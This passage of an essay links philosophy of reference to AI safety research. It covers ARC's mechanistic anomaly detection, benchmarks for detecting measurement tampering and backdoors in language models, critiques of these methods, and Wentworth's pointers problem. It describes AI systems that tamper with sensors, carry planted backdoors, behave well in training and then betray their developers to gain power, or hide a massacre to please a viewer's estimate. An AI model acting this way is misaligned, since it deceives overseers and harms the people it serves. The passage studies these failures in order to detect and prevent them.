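The chain from the emperor Napoleon to Kripke's aardvark is deviant too. Kripke excluded it by requiring that speakers intend to keep a name's reference. He acknowledged that this requirement takes the notion of reference for granted, so it can't be used to define a normal chain for someone who doesn't yet know what the word refers to.

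That leaves a statistical definition, under which the normal cause is the one that accounts for nearly all the cases people trust. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to develop this idea.

### The usual reason for a picture of a diamond

In November 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) proposed starting from scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. In the predictor's forecasts for these scenes, millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it hardly changes between frames. Researchers would look for why the predictor's computation so often produces this very specific pattern. In a predictor that simulates physics, the reason might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.

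They would then check whether the same reason applies to a new plan. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but the arrangement of atoms has changed, so the usual reason no longer applies. ARC argues that it wouldn't apply even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica. The atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them. The swap was a huge disturbance, and the picture stayed the same only because the robber engineered that result.

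This is *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, it looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary. It doesn't require a definition of "diamond", only a set of scenes in which people are confident that nobody tampered with anything.

### Gliders

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through the method in a much simpler world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps if nothing gets in its way.

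Scientists who know none of this watch two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps (0.001 × 0.001). The scientists see this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, so they guess that some object travels from A to B. They call it a glider, without knowing what it consists of.

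The scientists train a model to predict the sensor readings. Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and reads off the two cells. The scientists can now look inside the model to find out why A–B patterns are so common.

1. Treat all cells as independent. This predicts no connection between the sensors, so it can't explain the extra patterns.
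2. Add that a glider sometimes appears at the start. Five given cells are all alive with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and a glider heading from A towards B can start in any of four shapes. If we ignore the cells that must be empty, that makes about 0.004%.
3. Add that most cells soon die, so a glider will probably meet nothing on its way.
4. Apply the rules. A glider that passes A reaches B 25 × 4 = 100 steps later.

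The predicted rate is now about 0.004%, which is less than half the observed rate but 40 times the rate for independent sensors. ARC considers it good enough for an illustration. To find out whether a particular A–B pattern came from a glider, the scientists check whether the events in this explanation took place in the model's run. The pattern came from a glider if one formed and nothing blocked it, and it was a coincidence if two unrelated cells happened to come alive 100 steps apart.

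A fuller explanation would also include rarer reasons, such as an "acorn", a small pattern that grows for a long time and might set off both sensors. (ARC isn't sure that it could.) Nobody has labelled these reasons, so the scientists need a rule for telling gliders from acorns. ARC's rule is easiest to state when the reasons are separate, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N. The scientists choose a small number ε that they believe is larger than the share of all bad reasons in their trusted data. A set *S* of reasons is *plausibly good* if it accounts for nearly all of the effect:

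sum of *p*_k over *S* ≥ (1 − ε) × (*p*₁ + … + *p*_N)

The scientists flag a new case if any plausibly good set fails to explain it. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the connection between the sensors, acorns account for 0.01%, and ε is 0.1%. Gliders alone form a plausibly good set, but they don't explain a pattern that came from an acorn, so the scientists flag that pattern. Acorns alone explain far less than 99.9% of the connection, so every plausibly good set includes gliders, and the scientists never flag a pattern that came from a glider.

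When the reasons are separate, then, the rule flags any case whose reason accounts for no more than ε of the effect. "Normal" just means common, so the scientists can apply the rule without knowing what a glider is, but the rule will also flag harmless reasons if they are rare enough. ARC imagines a predictor with a billion equally important reasons for objects to stay put. With ε at one in a billion, the rule couldn't distinguish any one of them from tampering.

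Deciding what counts as a separate reason is harder. Every new case has some feature that was rare in the trusted data, perhaps a particular combination of live cells far from the sensors. If we split "a glider travels from A to B" into gliders with that feature and gliders without it, the first group would account for less than ε, and the rule would flag the new case. Every other case could be flagged the same way. ARC hopes to exclude such splits because the explanation never uses the extra feature. This is much like the qua problem, since the method has to prefer natural reasons to gerrymandered ones and can't do so by frequency alone.

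### New causes that are harmless

Another pattern in the Game of Life, a *glider gun*, sends out gliders one after another. These gliders are as real as any other, but the method would probably flag them because they don't fit the scientists' explanation, which starts with a glider appearing at random. The method has picked out a whole causal history, when the scientists wanted only one part of it.

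In the vault, this would make the AI less useful. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted scenes, and the AI later stops a robber with a clever new defence. The diamond is safe for an unusual reason, and the method may flag the defence as readily as it flags tampering.

ARC thinks that a second sensor might help, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted scenes, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. For a new plan, the method would look for an explanation that accounts for this past agreement and for each sensor's new reading, but not for why the sensors agree *now*. It would raise an alarm if it found one. If a robber has tampered with both sensors, such an explanation exists, because the tampering accounts for each new reading without involving the diamond. If a clever defence has kept the diamond safe, each reading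 can be explained only through the diamond's safety, which also made the sensors agree in the past, so there should be no alarm.

Dretske thought, for a similar reason, that a state which two senses can trigger represents what the senses have in common. ARC concedes that the method can't distinguish one point on the causal path from another when there is only one sensor. It might be able to with two, but that requires a precise account of explanation, which ARC did not yet have.

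ARC also worked out what the method would probably classify as a strawberry. The scientists now start from the fact that a certain shape, colour, flavour and set of seeds usually occur together, and they require any explanation to account for 99.9999% of this.

| Object on the plate | Why it has these properties | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Berry that a robot picked in a field | It grew on an ordinary plant | Strawberry, if the two-sensor idea works |
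| Imitation from a laboratory | Someone copied the look and flavour | Not a strawberry |
| Atom-for-atom replica | A machine copied a real berry | Not a strawberry |
| Berry from a plant with a synthesised genome | A laboratory copied the genes | Not a strawberry |
| Berry that was smashed and rebuilt | Someone restored it | Probably not a strawberry |

ARC came to consider the verdict on the replica "exactly the right behavior", though it at first looked like a mistake in the method. ARC compares the case with an AI that has to move a person from one place to another and does so by killing her and creating a perfect copy at the destination.

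This seems right for individuals, and Kripke would agree, because a perfect copy of Feynman isn't Feynman. But it conflicts with Putnam's account of kinds, on which H2O that a chemist makes from hydrogen and oxygen is water because it has the same structure as the samples. If the trusted examples were all mined diamonds, ARC's method would presumably reject laboratory-grown ones, whose lattice exists for an unusual reason, even though the FTC and many buyers call them diamonds. Strawberries may be different, because many biologists define species by common descent, and a replica has no ancestors. So only some words require a normal history, and the method doesn't identify which. This makes it more promising as an alarm than as a translation. If it flags a laboratory-grown diamond, someone has to spend time checking the stone, but a translation that denied it was a diamond would be wrong.

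### Tests on language models

Researchers have tested simpler methods without waiting for a theory of explanation. An early example, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), introduced four sets of text examples in which several measurements are meant to indicate whether some outcome occurred. In the trusted part of each set, the measurements always match the truth. The rest includes some fakes, in which every measurement is positive but the outcome didn't occur. The method has to find these fakes without seeing the true answers.

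One task turns the guarded diamond into short Python programs. A "vault" is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then check the highest shine and the highest hardness among the vault's items, and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake, the robber removes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that the other two checks pass.

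| Task | Measurements | Training examples | Fakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | Shine, hardness, printed contents | 25,000 in each of eight versions | 8% | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Will an AI in a story meet its profit target? | An auditor's three checks | 3,825 | 13% | Best method beat baselines but was far from perfect |
| Does a text meet a condition? | Three features of an edited version | 5,313 | 2% | Best method clearly beat baselines |
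| Is a program correct? | Five to ten test results | 113,560 | 4.5% | New methods did worse than baselines |

The score was the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The most consistent of the new methods looked for signs of inconsistent measurements, on the theory that whatever makes one sensor contradict another resembles successful tampering. It did well on the first three tasks. But the models were small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and Roger and colleagues made up the tampering themselves. They considered the diamond task the least realistic of the four.

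In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) returned to models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. They fitted detectors on easy questions in which the model behaved as it does for Alice, then tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob's cases among hard questions. The original setup made this too easy, since a detector could succeed just by noticing that the prompt didn't contain "Alice". So they used 16 names for each character and tested on names the detectors hadn't seen, which made detection harder in most tasks.

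The best detector for each arithmetic task scored at least 0.976 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Results on other subjects varied widely. For questions about city populations, the best detector scored 0.987 on Mistral 7B but 0.581 on Llama 3.1 8B, although both models had learned to treat the two characters differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

The detectors also did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when their answers would differ. This is encouraging for mechanistic anomaly detection, which is supposed to detect when a model gives a familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason. But the detectors could also have produced this result by responding only to the type of name in the prompt.

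Better results came from planted *backdoors*, which leave a model behaving normally until its input contains a secret trigger, such as a checkerboard pattern that makes it classify any picture as an aeroplane. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects its performance on a new input and on trusted ones. If the model handles the new input by the same mechanism as the trusted ones, its performance on both should tend to rise and fall together. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend on changes to the weights that hardly affect the trusted inputs, and performance on an input containing the trigger should vary separately.

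Across seven attacks on image models and four sets of images, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models, it scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for every type of backdoor, including in models whose makers had disguised the backdoor's internal activity. Keenan and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that it detects images unlike those the model learned from. This is a success for their purposes, but in the vault the same behaviour could cause the false alarm about a clever defence. In one image model, however, the different types of abnormal input formed separate groups, so people might be able to inspect a group once and ignore it if it was harmless.

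### Can half a trick give it away?

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for just over a year, explained in the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of its plans. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi (2025) imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this rescue and still exclude tampering. His colleagues at ARC agreed that such cases would cause false alarms, but expected false alarms only when something outlandish happened. He suspects that a slightly different drill might be enough to cause one.

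ARC's proposed solution relies on tampering being fragile. If the AI carried out only half of an honest defence, the diamond might be gone, but the cameras would still agree with each other. If it carried out only half of a plan to tamper with the cameras, one might show the diamond and another an empty pedestal. So developers could have the predictor forecast what would happen if the AI left out various parts of its plan, and reject the plan if any forecast shows the cameras disagreeing. The most consistent method in the 2023 benchmark relied on a similar clue. ARC's proposal also defines an abnormal cause without referring to how often it occurs, so a new defence needn't count as abnormal just because it is new.

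Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but finds several gaps. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and leaving out part of that plan might mean that nobody gets hired, so the cameras would agree. The robber might also be tampering. Half of an honest defence would then protect only some of the cameras, the others would show something different, and the test would reject an honest plan. ARC had no answer to this second problem. Another option is to remove parts of the explanation of why a plan works, rather than parts of the plan, but Matolcsi never understood what this would involve. For example, it is hard to know whether the predicted pictures would still agree after removing the fact that gravity is constant from the explanation of an honest defence.

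ARC also hoped to catch an AI that behaves well in training and betrays its developers later. Matolcsi replies that such an AI may act for the same reason in both cases, to gain as much power as it can. Whether its betrayal counts as abnormal depends on how broadly we describe that reason, and the trusted examples fit both the broad description and the narrow one.

In December 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* predicted significant progress within six months on defining what an explanation is and on checking whether it covers a particular case. By mid-2026, mechanistic anomaly detection had become an optional part of ARC's plans. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tried to understand why models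 perform well.

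## Miasma: adding descriptions to causes when the theory behind a word is false

People who ask where a strawberry came from have a roughly correct idea of where strawberries usually come from, and the AI only has to work out whether it still holds. For a long time, doctors had no roughly correct explanation of epidemics. Many of them blamed *miasma*, bad air that supposedly rose from rotting matter. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, but whose overseers still believe that miasma does.

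Suppose ten guests fall ill at a party. If people have no explanation for such clusters except miasma, Christiano and colleagues want the AI to answer that miasma was present. Something real produces these clusters and allows people to make confident judgements about miasma, so the word should apply to it. Now suppose a bioterrorist looks up who was at the party and poisons all ten. People may blame miasma again, but the AI should not, because the poisoning matches the usual pattern only by coincidence.

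### A cause and its role

If "miasma" names whatever makes people who were together fall ill together, then the poison is miasma. If the word names whatever fits people's beliefs about miasma, then miasma has to be a foul vapour from rotting matter that causes flu. No such vapour exists, so the AI would have to deny that there was miasma even when the guests had a virus.

To get both verdicts right, "miasma" has to name a cause that plays a certain role, perhaps something people pick up from the air of a place. The virus plays this role, even though it doesn't come from rotting matter, but the poison doesn't. We can show the difference by intervening in the AI's world model to add an eleventh guest who isn't on any list. She might well catch the virus, but the poisoner, who works from a list, would miss her.

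ARC's rule that normal causes are common ones would also exclude the poisoner, since few past clusters came from poison. But if poisoners had secretly caused half of the clusters, poison would be a normal cause under the rule, while people who found out would probably say that the deaths in those clusters had never been due to miasma.

A plate of bad oysters is a harder case, because it contains both microbes and rotting matter, but the guests swallowed it rather than breathing it in. Christiano and colleagues expect fuzzy boundaries here because the human model of miasma is so inaccurate. They would never accept a case about miasma as a counterexample to a training method, and regard the right answer as a matter for philosophy rather than machine learning. They want answers only to questions that already mean something to people and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who understood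 what had happened. This limit is sensible for a research project, but people can't easily tell which of their own words, like "miasma", have a false theory behind them.

### Words that ought to fail

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar word, "phlogiston". Eighteenth-century chemists believed that things burn by releasing a substance with this name. If they introduced the word for "whatever causes combustion", it named oxygen, and "phlogiston exists" was true all along. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, reviews the complaint that the pure causal theory makes reference too easy, because a word for the unknown cause of something real could never fail to refer.

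Putnam didn't accept this consequence. He proposed giving speakers the *benefit of the doubt* by assuming that they would accept a reasonable correction if their description fits nothing because of a factual mistake. Niels Bohr's early description of electrons was false, but he later revised it, so we can take him to have been talking about electrons from the start. Putnam thought that no reasonable correction would turn the description of phlogiston into a description of oxygen. Hao objects that Putnam gives no way to tell which corrections are reasonable.

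An AI also can't infer that a human word refers to something just because people predict well with it. *Structural realism beyond physics* (Tulodziecki 2016) describes the predictions of William Farr, a Victorian medical statistician who believed in miasma. Farr expected cholera to kill more people on low ground near water, where miasma should be thickest. In London, he found 102 deaths per 10,000 people in districts less than 20 feet above the Thames. The figure fell to a third of that (34) on the third 20-foot step and to a sixth (17) on the sixth. Later epidemics did not follow this pattern, and differences in water supply explain only part of why it fit at first. Tulodziecki concludes that miasma was essential to Farr's predictions even though it did not exist.

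### What the description adds

*Hybrid theories* of reference combine a causal link with a description. In 1973, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed that people's beliefs help determine which cause counts. He held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it, even if the name first belonged to something else. This is how he explained the shift in "Madagascar". The beliefs can be false, because their source is what determines the reference. But beliefs about miasma had several sources. Pathogens produced the belief that illness clusters in crowded houses, and refuse heaps produced the belief that miasma stinks. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, argues that Evans's theory also gives unintuitive results when the causal source is the wrong one, and when it faces the qua problem.

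Frederick Kroon and David Lewis hold a view called *causal descriptivism*, on which a word refers to whatever fits a description involving causes, such as "the thing that people were naming when this word began" or "the thing in the air that makes people ill". *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023) presents causal descriptivism as an attempt to save the traditional account of meaning by building Kripke's theory into it.

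Devitt and Sterelny answer the qua problem by requiring whoever introduces a word to have a suitable description in mind. This also explains how a word can fail to refer. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, explains that the introduction fails if the description is false of the thing being named. If someone introduced "miasma" as "the vapour that causes this sickness" and no vapour caused it, the word names nothing. But this requirement may make words fail too easily. Suppose people introduced "cat" for "that animal species", and the creatures turned out to be demons. On this theory there would be no cats, whereas Kripke was inclined to say that cats had turned out not to be animals.

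Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher's version, from 2000, is probably the easiest for a developer to apply. Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, quotes their definition, which has three ingredients:

1. samples of the kind;
2. *foils*, which are things outside the kind;
3. a list of properties that speakers can already describe. Every sample has all of them, and every foil lacks at least one.

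The word refers to whatever has the inner constitution that is one of the causes of each property in each sample and is absent from all the foils. Without the foils, "miasma" might refer to oxygen, because nobody could get a fever without breathing it. The foils rule oxygen out because they include healthy people, who breathe it too.

If the samples are flu outbreaks and the foils are healthy households and known poisonings, the definition should pick out the influenza virus and so yield both verdicts that Christiano and colleagues want. But Victorian doctors also blamed miasma for cholera, smallpox and the fevers of marshy districts, which are caused by a bacterium, a virus and a parasite. If the samples include all of these diseases, no single constitution explains them, and the word fails to refer. Stanford and Kitcher allow for this, because they treat the existence of a shared constitution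 as a conjecture that speakers make when they introduce a word.

All hybrid theories have to decide how much the description should contain. Hao starts from a formula by the philosopher Stathis Psillos:

*t* refers to *x* ⇔ *x* causes the phenomena, and *D*(*x*)

Here *D* describes how *x* is supposed to cause them. Oxygen fails the test for "phlogiston" because chemists thought phlogiston was an ingredient of the burning object that escaped into the air, and oxygen does not do this. If *D* is too detailed, nothing will satisfy it, and if it is not detailed enough, oxygen may count as phlogiston again.

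Hao solves this by including the experimental conditions in *D*. Early physicists believed that an electron has a definite position and momentum at all times, which quantum mechanics contradicts. But their belief was true enough for what could be measured with a *cloud chamber*, a device that shows the tracks of particles, and a chamber built to their instructions would still detect electrons. No set of conditions makes the description of phlogiston true. Hao's solution is harder to apply to "miasma" than to "electron", because nobody had an apparatus that isolated miasma.

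### Priestley's jar

In 1774 Joseph Priestley isolated the gas we now call oxygen by focusing sunlight on mercuric oxide. He judged it "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. He called it *dephlogisticated air* because he thought it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more phlogiston from a flame than common air could.

Hao reports Kitcher's view that whether Priestley's term referred to anything depended on the occasion. Priestley was referring to oxygen when he meant the gas he had isolated, but to nothing when he meant whatever fits the description "air without its phlogiston". In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue that kind words are ambiguous, a view with roots in Kitcher's work.

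Hao explains the difference with an example adapted from the philosopher Keith Donnellan. The chairman of a teetotallers' union hears that a man is drinking a martini at their party, and asks who it is. If nobody is drinking one, he isn't asking about anyone. But suppose his informant brings over a man who isn't drinking one, and the chairman says he will fine "the man drinking a martini". He is now talking about the man in front of him, though the description is false. Similarly, Priestley's term depended entirely on its description until he had the gas, after which he could use it for the gas itself. Hao accepts that some of Priestley's uses may have been ambiguous.

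A reporter would therefore have to translate each use of a word separately. If Priestley asks whether a candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air, the reporter should consult its variable for oxygen and answer yes. If he asks where the phlogiston went when the air lost it, the reporter has no corresponding variable to consult. "Miasma" may work the same way. A doctor who says that miasma killed four men in a ward may mean whatever killed them, but when he lectures on what miasma consists of, he may be referring to nothing. The question about the party resembles the remark about the ward, which is a reason to accept the answer that miasma was present.

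### Three candidates for "miasma"

A developer could try to make the choice explicit by scoring each candidate variable on *causal role* and *fit*. The candidates might be airborne pathogens, foul smells, and marsh air together with its mosquitoes. The score for causal role is the share of the outbreaks people blamed on miasma that the candidate really caused. Suppose airborne pathogens caused 60%, marsh mosquitoes 30% and smells none, and the other 10% were cholera from drinking water. The score for fit is the share of five common beliefs about miasma that are true of the candidate.

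| Belief about miasma | Airborne pathogens | Foul smells | Marsh air with mosquitoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It spreads through the air | yes | yes | yes |
| It comes from rotting matter | no | yes | yes |
| It smells bad | no | yes | yes |
| It gathers over low, wet ground | no | yes | yes |
| Crowding and poor ventilation make it worse | yes | yes | no |
| **Fit** | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Causal role** | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

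If *w* is the weight on causal role, then

score = *w* × causal role + (1 − *w*) × fit

| Weight on causal role | Airborne pathogens | Foul smells | Marsh air with mosquitoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | **0.80** | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.55** |
| 0.8 | **0.56** | 0.20 | 0.40 |

"Miasma" refers to foul smells if *w*, the weight on causal role, is below 0.4, to marsh air if *w* is between 0.4 and about 0.57, and to airborne pathogens above that. The answer Christiano and colleagues want about the party therefore requires a fairly heavy weight on causal role. At equal weights, the word refers to marsh air, even though marsh air is only second best on both measures, and the AI would have to tell people that there was no miasma at a winter party in the hills where everyone caught flu.

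The result also depends on which candidates the developer considers. "Pathogens of any kind" caused every outbreak in the example, including the cholera, so its causal role is 1. It fits only the belief about crowding, so its fit is 0.2. At equal weights it scores 0.6, higher than any of the original three. The result depends on the samples too. If they consisted only of Farr's cholera deaths, each of the original three would have a causal role close to 0, and foul smells would score highest at almost any weight, even though they caused none of the deaths.

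Scoring one word at a time can also hide the fact that something fits a different word better. Farr thought that each disease had its own *zymotic material*, which became airborne by interacting with the miasma from decomposing matter. Pathogens fit that description better than they fit "miasma", so an AI translating Farr might match them to "zymotic material" and look for something else to match "miasma", perhaps finding nothing. Even this match is loose. *Abandoning the Realism Debate* argues that the zymotic theory, despite its success, had hardly anything in common with germ theory.

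Hartry Field's theory of *partial reference* doesn't require choosing a single referent. Isaac Newton didn't know that "mass" could mean either of two quantities that relativity distinguishes, proper mass and relativistic mass. Field held that Newton's word partially referred to both, and that a simple sentence containing it is true if it is true of both. If "miasma" partially refers to the three original candidates, "miasma spreads through the air" is true because it holds for all three. "Miasma made the guests ill" holds only for pathogens, so it is neither true nor false. A reporter can therefore answer some questions without settling what the word names, but not the question about the party.

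Schloeder thinks that even partial reference settles too much. When chemists discovered isotopes, they had to consider whether Radium G, a product of radioactive decay that they couldn't chemically separate from lead, was lead. Schloeder argues that the earlier meaning of "lead" left all the options open, and that chemists chose among them. If "lead" had partially referred to every isotope, "Radium G is lead" would already have been neither true nor false. That would have favoured one option, giving up "lead" as the name of an element.

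### Is this descriptivism again?

The Gödel case was supposed to show that what people believe about someone doesn't determine whom they are talking about. Causal descriptivists reply that it counts only against some descriptions, since "the man from whom this use of the name descends" fits Gödel and not Schmidt. Their critics answer that this description fits Gödel only because the chain of speakers already leads to him, so it contributes nothing to fixing the reference. They also object that few people have ever thought about such chains. Causal descriptivists can say that speakers' judgements about Gödel and Schmidt show that they follow the description without being able to state it.

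It is hard to see what would settle this. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, suspects that after such a long debate the two sides may no longer understand the question in the same way. For translation, it matters more which mistaken beliefs each standard allows. If most beliefs about miasma must be true, the word can't refer to pathogens, which fit only two of the five beliefs in the table. If only the account of the role must be true, it can refer to pathogens even if people are wrong about the smell, the rot and the marshes. This second standard still fails if people are wrong about the role itself, as they were with phlogiston.

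Like Devitt and Sterelny, Hao requires only the person who introduces a word to associate the description with it. A child who has only heard adults mention miasma can therefore ask about the same thing they were talking about, if it exists. This preserves much of the causal theory's appeal.

Reinikainen raises the more practical difficulty that the words in a description must also get their reference from somewhere. If every word needs a true description, there are no words available for the first description. Children also learn "dog" before "animal", so they don't seem to need the broader word to learn the narrower one. A reporter can therefore use the description "something people pick up from the air of a place" only if it can already translate "people", "air" and "place".

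Reinikainen's own theory could help with that. He argues that words for observable kinds such as cats and water need no description, because one property of each kind explains most of its others. Being a cat, unlike being a mammal, explains both why an animal has whiskers and why it hunts. He doesn't extend the claim to highly theoretical words like "electron". A developer could therefore translate ordinary words from samples first, then use them to describe the role of "miasma". "Ill" might still be a problem, since the conditions people call illness may share no property that explains most of their others.

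The description could also come from a later theory. In *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, Iikawa and Sasaki argue that future theorists help determine what present words refer to. As Hao explains their view, the future theory must share some descriptions with past speakers and explain why those descriptions picked out the right thing. An AI's world model could perhaps serve as the future theory, which seems promising for a word that the better theory would keep, such as "electron". But a theory that has dropped "miasma" contains no description of it to use, and an AI that never used human words would have no such description for any word.

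### When nothing fits

The scoring method always produces a winner, even when every candidate is bad. Suppose the word is "phlogiston" and the candidate is oxygen, with a causal role of 1 and a fit of 0. If the weight on causal role is 0.8, oxygen scores 0.8, more than anything in the table of scores for "miasma" except foul smells at the opposite weighting. The method lets a strong causal role make up for a low fit, whereas Psillos's formula requires a candidate to satisfy both conditions.

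A hybrid standard therefore needs a separate minimum for each measure. If a candidate must have a causal role of at least 0.5 and a fit of at least 0.3, only airborne pathogens pass among the four candidates for "miasma". Raising the minimum fit to 0.5 rules out all four. The first setting gives the answer Christiano and colleagues want, and the second gives Tulodziecki's verdict that miasma did not exist.

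The AI also needs a way to report that nothing met the standard. "No, there was no miasma" could mean that the guests were poisoned, or that miasma doesn't exist. People who hear it after a flu outbreak may conclude that the sick guests pose no danger to anyone else. A plain "yes" might send them to clear away the refuse. Even under a strict standard, the AI could do better by saying, in words they already have, that something in the air of the room made the guests ill but didn't come from rotting matter. This answer doesn't explain germs, and narrow questions of the kind Christiano and colleagues care about don't require the AI to do so.

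Ordinary labels won't teach an AI to answer that there is no such thing as miasma. People who believe in miasma will label some outbreaks "miasma" and others "not miasma", but never "there is no such thing", so training on their labels penalises the AI whenever it gives the right answer. Developers could instead use words that are now known to refer to something or to nothing, and adjust the two minimums until "electron" passes with Bohr's early beliefs and "phlogiston" fails. A range of settings would still be possible, and whether "miasma" passes might depend on which one they chose.

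## Ghosts: do human words name things in the world or variables in human minds?

People mostly ask about miasma because they don't want to get ill. An AI can tell them that there is no miasma and still help by explaining how the illness spreads. It is harder to help people who care about something that doesn't exist for its own sake. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) imagines someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, which is more than wanting to believe that they are. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for such a person if there are no ghosts.

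### Values and latent variables

Wentworth wants people he will never meet to be happy, so his values depend on more than what he can see and hear. He will never learn whether most of them are happy, so his values also depend on things he doesn't know. Even if he looked closely, he might not be able to tell, because unhappy people sometimes smile. A complete list of what every particle is doing would also be the wrong input to his values, because he cares about people and trees rather than molecules, and people had values before anyone knew about quantum fields.

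He concludes that human values are functions of latent variables in people's models of the world. He also insists that people care about how things actually are, so an AI that tricks him into thinking all is well hasn't made things well. These two claims are hard to combine if nothing outside a person's model corresponds to the variable "ghost", because then there is no actual state of the ghosts for that person to care about.

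To make this precise, Wentworth models a person as an agent that chooses an action *a* to maximise

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)]

Here *X* stands for all the variables in the agent's model, *u*(*X*) is how good things are, and do(*a*) is an intervention that sets the action to *a*. The agent works only with the expected value E, its estimate of *u*(*X*), and may never learn the actual value. In a later review of his post, Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the engraver left our names off, we might never find out, but we still wouldn't have got what we wanted.

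An AI that confuses someone's estimate of a thing with the thing itself can do great harm. Wentworth describes an AI that shows someone pictures from possible futures and asks her to rank them. Suppose a future is worth 1 if a massacre doesn't happen and 0 if it does. Plan A prevents the massacre with probability 0.8, and if it happens anyway, reporters cover it. Plan B lets the massacre happen but keeps reporters out. Someone who sees no pictures of graves is 95% sure there was no massacre.

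| Plan | Average real value | Average value in the viewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A: try to prevent the massacre | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| B: hide the massacre | 0 | 0.95 |

An AI that maximises her estimate chooses plan B. It could instead describe the plans and let her rank them, but people can't foresee everything a plan will do. Some plans may not fit their model of the world, as genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's. Predictions made with the human model may be wrong, but the AI's own model may contain nothing for human values to apply to.

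The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or which functions of another model's variables, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what makes them correspond. Christiano, Cotra and Xu left the same question unanswered in their account of translation. In the pointers problem, it affects an AI's goals as well as its answers.

The word "latent" can hide a disagreement about whether human words name things in the world or variables in human minds. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its camera feed to an AI and a person. The shapes of nearby objects are latent for both, and both are guessing at the same shapes, although the AI may guess much better. Wentworth's latent variables instead belong to one person's model, and it is an open question whether anything else matches them.

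### A corridor with an extra square

Nine years earlier, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had studied an agent that replaces its own model, as the diamond maximiser does when it learns nuclear physics. The agent's goal gives a utility to every state of the old model, and the agent needs utilities for the states of the new one. De Blanc uses a function φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state *s* is then a weighted average:

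*U*_new(*s*) = sum over old states *o* of φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*_old(*o*)

To find φ, he pairs it with a second function, φ⁻¹, that goes from old states to new ones and need not be a true inverse. Suppose we translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should agree on what the agent will observe. So de Blanc chooses the pair of functions that minimises

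Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new models' probabilities of moving between states after action *x*, and A₀ and A₁ are their probabilities of each observation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they match.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search, repeated ten times from random starting points, gave this φ as its best result:

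| | New square 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

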